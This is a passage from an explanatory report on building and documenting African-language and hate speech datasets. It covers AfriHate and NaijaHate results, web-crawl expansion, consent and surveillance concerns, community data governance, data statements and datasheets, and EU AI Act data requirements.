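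Results were much worse where the team had found few hateful tweets. The Yoruba data has 150, and the team reserved at least 100 tweets of each kind for testing, which left at most 50 hateful tweets for training. On hateful Yoruba tweets, the detector trained only on Yoruba scored 7, the one trained on all the languages scored 12, and GPT-4o, which had seen only 20 examples, scored 53.

All these scores are for tweets collected the same way as the training tweets. NaijaHate's best score fell from about 83% to 34% on random tweets, and AfriHate's detectors would probably also do worse on them. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias and ask people not to use models built on their data to remove posts automatically. Other researchers have since used AfriHate to test models. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025), for example, uses it to evaluate a model adapted to African social media.

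### More African web pages

The AfirkaLLM project in Pretoria found that African languages made up 0.057% of Common Crawl and tried to enlarge the crawl. The laboratory behind the project, Data Science for Social Impact, had 85 contributors in 19 countries list 700 web addresses in 34 languages. Because a crawler follows links, one address can lead it to many pages. After the campaign, the late-2025 crawl collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 sites and added 343,000 pages in African languages. If those were among the 28.75 million, they made up only about 1.2% of the total, perhaps because many African sites publish mostly in English, French or Arabic.

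Between two crawls, the number of pages rose sharply in some languages, nearly quadrupling in Setswana and growing by 160% in Luganda. With only two crawls to compare, some of this growth might have happened without the campaign. The counts may also include mislabelled pages.

The laboratory then combined its checked pages with existing open collections. After it removed duplicates and about 9 million documents that were too short, it had 16.5 million documents in 256 languages, totalling 18.6 billion tokens. Its own checked pages make up less than 1% of those documents. Removing short documents makes sense for web pages but would exclude most social-media posts. Of the 256 languages, 173 have fewer than a million tokens each, which is too little text to train a language model on that language alone.

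The project's next step was to train a model on 40 of these languages, giving the smaller ones a larger share. The October 2026 post describing the corpus documents the growth in text but does not include results from that experiment, so it provides no evidence that a model improved.

Other work suggests that the gains may be uneven. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied existing models that were trained further on African languages. They describe this as a practical way to adapt a model, but say it often brings limited improvement in harder skills such as mathematical reasoning. They attribute this partly to training text that covers some subjects poorly and lacks the knowledge these tasks require.

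### A coalition with a target of three billion people

Much more money is now available. In September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. The coalition aims to reach more than three billion people in five years by coordinating existing work better, according to the Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026).

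This target doesn't specify which languages the partners will cover, how much text they will collect, who will own it or how anyone will judge whether models have improved. There is also no clear budget for the data. A week earlier, the foundation had committed $1 billion to AI, but for health, education and farming in general. Individual collections cost far less. African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026) mentions a $2.2 million Gates grant that supported one release of African-language data in late 2025.

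A target for people reached also favours languages with many speakers. Whitehead (2026), in *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*, reports that the chosen projects cover languages with over 500 million speakers. There are just over 50 of these languages, roughly 2.5% of Africa's total. The coalition could meet its target while leaving out most of the world's languages.

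The Mozilla Data Collective pays more attention to who controls the data. A subsidiary of the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, it runs a platform where communities can share datasets on terms they choose. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told the Associated Press that the "original sin" of many AI tools was training on language data scraped from the internet.

The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which promotes a multilingual internet, announced a "minimum viable dataset" framework for determining the least data a language needs in *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*. Communities can use the framework to assess how well AI represents their language and decide what to collect for a given goal, such as making the language searchable online or building a translation tool. The announcement gives no minimum number of words, which is reasonable because a search engine needs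 much less text than a chatbot. The framework also requires accurate cultural knowledge and community consent. CODI has yet to turn it into a toolkit, so there is no evidence on whether datasets built this way produce better models.

### Translated or original text

Developers can also translate English text into a language with little available text, which is far cheaper than collecting posts. For example, they have used software to translate English educational pages into 200 million tokens of Swahili. Translation can supply text on science and mathematics, which people seldom write about in Swahili online. Translated questions are also useful for testing because their content is the same in every language.

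But translated text covers the topics English speakers chose to write about, and contains little of the slang, spelling and language mixing that Swahili speakers use with one another. CODI summarises the problem as "Translation is not representation." *SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023), a competition based on AfriSenti, supplied lists of positive and negative words to help participants' software, using a translated list where a language had no handmade one. A translated list gives the software a starting point, but one made from English insults would not include "aboki", because its literal meaning is friendly.

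Translation software is also least accurate in the languages that most need new data. A Gates Foundation report published in September warned that if a pregnant Malawian woman said her water had broken, a model might translate this as saying she had "thrown away water". A model trained on text containing an error like this would learn a false meaning.

Original text, by contrast, records how people write but may cover few subjects, a gap that Yu and colleagues describe. Translated textbooks could therefore be more useful for a chatbot that answers school questions in Swahili, while a hate speech detector needs posts by Swahili speakers. In NaijaHate, even original text in Nigerian Pidgin did not help when it came from news reports instead of tweets.

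### The case against collecting people's posts

Some researchers object to collecting social-media posts at all. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, studied Bengali, which has more than 260 million speakers but few language tools. They declined to collect posts, the usual source for such studies, for two reasons. First, including marginalised people in data exposes them to surveillance, which Ruha Benjamin calls the "visibility trap". Second, people who post online often don't expect researchers to use their words, so taking them repeats a colonial pattern of powerful outsiders extracting something of value from a community for profit or control.

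Hate speech data is a clear example of the surveillance risk. Software that finds insults against politicians can be retrained on different labels to find criticism of them. In five of AfriHate's 15 languages, including Amharic and Tigrinya, politics was the most common target of the hateful tweets. A government could adapt that data to search for its opponents. Nigeria's government blocked Twitter for about seven months from June 2021, after the platform deleted a tweet by the president.

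A person's wording can also reveal who they are. Das and colleagues explain that Bengali speakers in Bangladesh and India commonly use different words for water, and that Hindus and Muslims tend to differ in their names and vocabulary. A model trained on enough local posts could learn to guess a writer's religion. The NaijaHate and AfriHate teams replaced usernames with a placeholder, but this doesn't remove clues in the wording. People can also often find a public post by searching for its exact words.

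Collecting posts can be criticised as extraction even if no one misuses the data. NaijaHate drew on posts by 2.8 million people, far more than a small team could ask for permission. The project paid its annotators but not the people who wrote the tweets. A company could train a product on such text and sell that product to the people who wrote it. They cannot easily withdraw their words, because deleting a post does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

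Das and colleagues could not avoid social media entirely, because at least seven of the 19 existing Bengali datasets they reused came wholly or partly from social-media sites. Reusing the data exposed nobody new, but the people who wrote those posts may never have agreed to the original use or the reuse.

Their results also suggest that local data is not necessarily fair. They trained 38 models to rate how positive a text is, and tested them on sentences that differed only in the identity they expressed. One model scored a sentence about the importance of water 0.98 out of 1 when it used the word for water common in Bangladesh, and 0.11 when it used the word common in India. Sentences about men were rated more positively by 61% of the models, and sentences about women by 24%. Most of the datasets' developers were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi, but the study found no significant link between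 their backgrounds and the direction of the bias. However, developers of only 12 datasets replied, so the study could easily have missed a link.

### The harm of being left out

Leaving people out also harms them. In 2025, South Africa's health department endorsed a WhatsApp chatbot that answers young people's questions about HIV prevention, sex and mental health. African Business reports that it is available only in English, so it may not reach the people who most need it. Togo's government evidently sees harm in being left out too, since it has asked citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for models of the country's languages (Barker, 2026, *Africa's AI challenge*).

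Staying out of datasets may not protect people from being monitored. Muhammad and colleagues write that parts of the Global South have had either no moderation of hate speech or censorship by software that matches keywords and ignores context. A government or platform can search for words in a language that its software handles poorly, and will then punish more people by mistake. The American-trained detector made this kind of mistake when it labelled the Hausa greeting as hate speech.

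This is a good argument for collecting text, but not for collecting it without consent. A health chatbot could learn from questions that volunteers wrote for the purpose. Hate speech is harder to collect this way, because few people would volunteer their own abusive posts, and abuse written on request may not resemble the real thing. A team may therefore have to choose between leaving the targets of hate unprotected and using posts whose authors did not consent.

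### Data under its speakers' control

Indigenous groups have developed rules for deciding collectively how their data is used. Under the CARE principles, published in 2019 by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, data should benefit the community as a whole, and the community should have authority over its use. Collective authority addresses a weakness in individual consent, since one person's posts can help a model recognise others who write the same way.

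The best-known example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori to record themselves reading sentences, and about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. The broadcaster used the recordings to build speech-recognition software. It releases its work under the Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence. As the data's guardian, the broadcaster decides who may use it, with the aim of benefiting Māori. It has refused to sell the recordings to outside companies.

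This arrangement addresses much of the charge of extraction, and it produced a working tool. It protects less against surveillance, because software that transcribes Māori speech could also help someone monitor it. It also relies on an organisation that speakers already trust. A language spoken in several countries, or by groups in conflict with one another, may have no such organisation, and whoever claims to speak for the community could exclude some of its members. AfirkaLLM involves the community more loosely. Its contributors chose which websites to add, and the project records each source's licence, but neither step involves asking the people who wrote the pages.

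Asking for consent also changes who is in the data. If a language had equal numbers of speakers in cities and villages, and 6% of the city dwellers and 2% of the villagers agreed to contribute, city dwellers would make up three quarters of the contributors. A project could correct this by recruiting more villagers, as pollsters do. It would be much harder to make up for people who refuse because they fear being watched, since their absence may depend more on their politics or religion than on where they live.

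## Documentation of who is in a dataset, and whether it is done

Someone who downloads a dataset usually can't tell from the posts who wrote them, how the collectors found them or who labelled them. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have asked dataset creators to publish this information with the data. Documentation helps other people judge whether a dataset suits the population they have in mind, though it doesn't make the dataset more balanced.

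### What a data statement contains

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, borrowed the idea of documenting who is in a dataset from psychology and medicine, where researchers give a standard description of the people they studied. They cite surveys of two conferences, held in 2009 and 2015, in which 33% to 81% of NLP papers didn't even name the language they studied. The unnamed language always appeared to be English.

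A data statement begins with the curation rationale, which explains which texts the creators chose and why. It then gives the language variety as a standard code and a description in words. The code "en-US" covers all American English, but the description can be as narrow as English spoken in Palo Alto, California.

The speaker demographics include the number of people who wrote or spoke the text, their age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status, and whether any have disordered speech. The annotator demographics give similar details, plus any relevant training, for the people who labelled the text and those who wrote the labelling instructions. Other fields cover when, where and for whom people were writing, the genre and topic, and the quality of any recordings. Creators who build a dataset from older ones also attach the statements for those. Later papers that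 use the dataset need only a summary of 60 to 100 words and a link to the full statement.

Bender and Friedman wrote a statement for a set of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. The collectors had gathered their first search terms from feminist Facebook groups, and about 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian cooking show. The annotators included 1,065 crowdworkers, for whom the statement gives only country of residence, and 16 people with a background in feminism. Only one of the 16 was a native English speaker, and most were native Danish speakers. The statement describes the tweets' authors much more vaguely, relying on general information about Twitter's users and on the collectors' impressions.

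McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, expanded the scheme to 17 sections, including ones on preprocessing, limitations and maintenance. If a program wrote or labelled the text, they ask dataset creators to describe, where possible, the people whose text trained the program. Creators usually can't do this for a commercial language model, because companies rarely publish their training data.

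### Datasheets and records of removed text

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a broader form of documentation in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A datasheet's questions apply to any kind of dataset, including photographs or medical records, and cover why the creators collected the data, what it contains, how they gathered it and who will maintain it. Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read all the questions before collecting data. A datasheet covers dialect and annotators' backgrounds less specifically than a data statement does. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman compared the two forms in *Data Statements* (2024) while revising the data statement.

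Documenting who wrote a corpus of web pages is difficult because the authors are mostly unknown. Dodge and colleagues consider identifying them infeasible and ethically questionable. They recommend instead that developers document where the text came from, what the corpus contains and what the filters removed. When they did this for C4, its largest source turned out to be Google's patent website. More than a tenth of those patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many may be machine translations. A description of authors' ages and genders would mean little for such text.

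Records of removed text are especially important for studying exclusion. Someone with only the finished C4 can count the documents labelled African American English (AAE), but can't tell how many the blocklist removed.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend that creators of hate speech datasets record the country as well as the language of the posts, hire annotators from the same place as the people who wrote the posts, and state the annotators' demographics. If a dataset is labelled only "English", its users can't tell whether Americans judged posts written by Nigerians.

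### A statement for "20,000 English tweets, 2022"

Suppose a set of tweets, each labelled abusive or harmless, is described only as "20,000 English tweets, 2022". The table gives an invented statement for this dataset and, for each field, a mistake it could prevent.

| Field | Statement | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | For training a detector of abuse against US politicians. Found by searching replies to 200 election candidates for 60 insults. | Using the dataset to estimate how common abuse is on Twitter |
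| Language variety | American English (en-US). Share of AAE unknown. | Applying the detector to Nigerian English without testing it first |
| Authors | 3,100 accounts, of which the busiest 150 wrote half the tweets. 44% gave a US location, 3% gave one elsewhere and 53% gave none that was usable. Age, gender and race unknown. | Splitting the tweets at random, which puts the same authors in the training and test sets |
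| Annotators | 12 students at one university in Ohio, aged 18–25, mostly women. All native speakers of American English, at most two of whom speak AAE. | Treating the labels on AAE tweets as reliable |
| Situation | Public replies from August to November 2022. | Assuming that the detector will work on private messages, or on posts from 2026 |
| Genre and topic | Short political arguments. | Using the detector to find bullying among schoolchildren |
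| Preprocessing | Removed 4,500 tweets of under five words and 1,700 that Twitter's software did not label as English. | Assuming that the detector can handle very short tweets, or that the dataset kept all the English ones |

The entries marked "unknown" in the statement are also useful, because they show that the collectors did not check the mix of authors. Readers of the original description could assume that they had.

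A data statement prevents a mistake only if readers compare the people it describes with the people their software will serve. Bender and Friedman give a hypothetical example in which an American hospital shares software that detects disease outbreaks from tweets. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, installs it and gets poor results. One component, a third-party language identifier, was trained on edited American and British English and discards most of the local tweets. If every component had come with a data statement, the Abuja staff could have spotted the problem before using the software. They would still have needed to read the documentation of a minor component and know how people in Abuja write on Twitter.

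### How often creators describe the people involved

In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages and found that 78 (58%) had no demographic information about annotators. Annotators' age and gender were each available for 33 datasets, their languages for 32, their nationality or other location details for 18, and their political leanings for only three. These gaps are worrying because judgements of offensiveness depend on what annotators know about the speaker, as Sap and colleagues' labelling experiment showed.

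*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and newer count that covers NLP research in general. It examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published at major conferences and in one journal between 2018 and 2025. Papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of tasks, though a paper that mentioned only "crowdworkers" counted as having done so. They reported annotators' proficiency in the language for only 24.0% of tasks and their training for only 18.7%. Papers on subjects such as hate speech and humour were somewhat more likely to give annotators' demographics, but their reporting was no better overall.

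Kunilovskaya and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract this information. On a sample that people had also checked, it matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (79.2%). Individual entries can be wrong, but model errors are unlikely to be the main reason for the low rates for training and language proficiency. The true rates may be even lower, since the team searched for papers that mentioned annotation in their titles or abstracts.

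English datasets document geographical origin least often. In Tonneau and colleagues' survey, none of the English hate speech datasets gave the origin of both the posts and the annotators. Most identified only the posts' platform. Where they mentioned the annotators' origin, they usually named only a crowdwork website, whose workers may live anywhere. Four of the six Spanish datasets and seven of the eleven Arabic ones gave both origins, and these matched at least partly. The numbers are small, but the difference from English is still large. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that speakers of some Arabic dialects can't understand one another, so researchers have to consider where annotators come from. Researchers working in English may treat English as American.

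The counts by Kunilovskaya's and Wang's teams cover annotators, whom researchers can ask about themselves. Descriptions of the people who wrote the posts are probably even rarer.

Popular datasets tend to have better documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards, the pages that describe datasets on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or well-funded teams may produce both better datasets and better cards. Even a complete card may not describe the people who wrote or annotated the text.

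### Whether documentation changes what people do

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, introduced a checklist that asks researchers about their data, annotation and ethics. To see whether reporting improved, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each annotation task a score:

score = details reported ÷ details that apply to the task.

The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, went up slightly more in 2022 and then grew more slowly. The study found no evidence that the checklist produced a large immediate improvement. One possible reason for the slowdown is that more researchers now use annotators to judge models' outputs, and such papers report fewer details. However, scores also levelled off among papers that create datasets, so the changing mix of papers can't be the whole explanation.

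This is weak evidence that the checklist failed. Only four yearly averages predate it, and many researchers may have adopted its recommendations early, since ACL based it on another conference's checklist from 2021. Reporting also became more similar across the three largest conferences, so the checklist may have improved the worst papers without improving the best.

Better reporting matters only if it changes how people use data. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd asked 23 engineers to think aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset, and gave 11 of them a datasheet. Those 11 consulted it, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others did. The result is encouraging, but the group was small and the engineers knew a researcher was listening. The study also doesn't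 show whether engineers with a datasheet would build software that works better for the people missing from the data.

Bender and Friedman acknowledged that they could not test the effects of data statements before people used them widely. They also described how a strict requirement could backfire. If conferences rejected papers without a complete statement, submissions from under-represented regions might fall, and other researchers might stop creating datasets and reuse old ones because they could copy the existing statements. To avoid this, they recommended widespread voluntary use before any standard is set, and mentoring for researchers who are new to the practice.

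### What European law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models in the EU, such as the models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement in August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

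The Commission's template for summarizing training data asks companies to name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, and to describe the languages in the data. It doesn't require a breakdown of authors by age, gender, race or country, so a summary could list Reddit as a source without describing who wrote the posts. One of the summary's main purposes is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, and a list of websites is more useful for that than a description of their authors.

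The Act's requirements for high-risk systems come closer to addressing demographic make-up. Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the developer intends the system to be used on, and take account of the place and setting of use. The Act therefore ties representativeness to a stated population, as survey researchers do, but it sets no numerical threshold or fixed list of groups to check.

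This duty covers only certain uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing credit. Moderating social-media posts is not one of them, so most hate speech detectors aren't covered. Developers of high-risk systems must also keep technical documentation that describes the origin, selection and labelling of their data, and the Act mentions datasheets as a format. This documentation is for regulators, and companies don't have to publish it.

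The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal did not delay the public summary of training content.

### When nobody knows who the authors are

Few people state their race or gender on social media, and software that infers these traits makes many errors and can expose what a person chose not to reveal. Article 10 of the EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards, and they must delete the data afterwards. This exception does little for teams that never had the data.

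McMillan-Major and Bender recommend that dataset creators without self-reported data use studies of a larger population, such as a survey of the platform's users, instead of classifying each author. This protects individuals, but the people in the dataset may differ from the larger population. An and Weber found that women made up a larger share of the users tweeting about flu than of those tweeting about losing a job. A survey of Twitter's users would give the same estimate for both datasets. A statement that relies on such a survey should therefore also explain how the collectors chose the posts and in which direction that might have shifted the demographic mix.

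Dataset creators can often report a range when they can't give a reliable figure. In the invented dataset, 44% of accounts gave a US location and 3% gave one elsewhere, so 94% of accounts with a known location are in the US (44 ÷ 47). But the other 53% could be anywhere, so the true share could be as low as 44% or as high as 97%. Publishing only the 94% would hide this uncertainty.

The country where a web page is hosted is a possible substitute for the author's country. Dodge and colleagues looked up 175,000 web addresses from C4 and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. Nigeria hosted only 0.03% as many, or about 27 addresses. Nigeria has tens of millions of English speakers, so they are probably under-represented, but the figure could greatly exaggerate the gap because a Nigerian company may rent space on an American computer. A data statement could include such a figure if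 it labelled it as the location of hosts, not authors.

Even totals can identify people in a small group. Bender and Friedman's statement for the hate speech tweets reports that one of the 16 expert annotators was South Asian and one was a native speaker of Swedish. Someone who knew the group could probably recognise them. The 2024 guide recommends giving ranges for small groups, and reporting totals for the whole dataset instead of each person's traits. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn that demands for better reporting should not push researchers to collect sensitive information that is unnecessary or unsafe.

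Overall figures are not enough to test whether a program works equally well for each group. If a statement reports that 15% of authors are over 60, a developer who wants to measure accuracy on their posts still needs to know which posts they wrote. As a compromise, Tonneau and colleagues suggest that creators publish an anonymised version of the dataset and share the full version on request, under conditions that protect users. If authors had agreed to state their ages, a team could keep that information in the restricted version. This arrangement works only while someone is available to answer requests.
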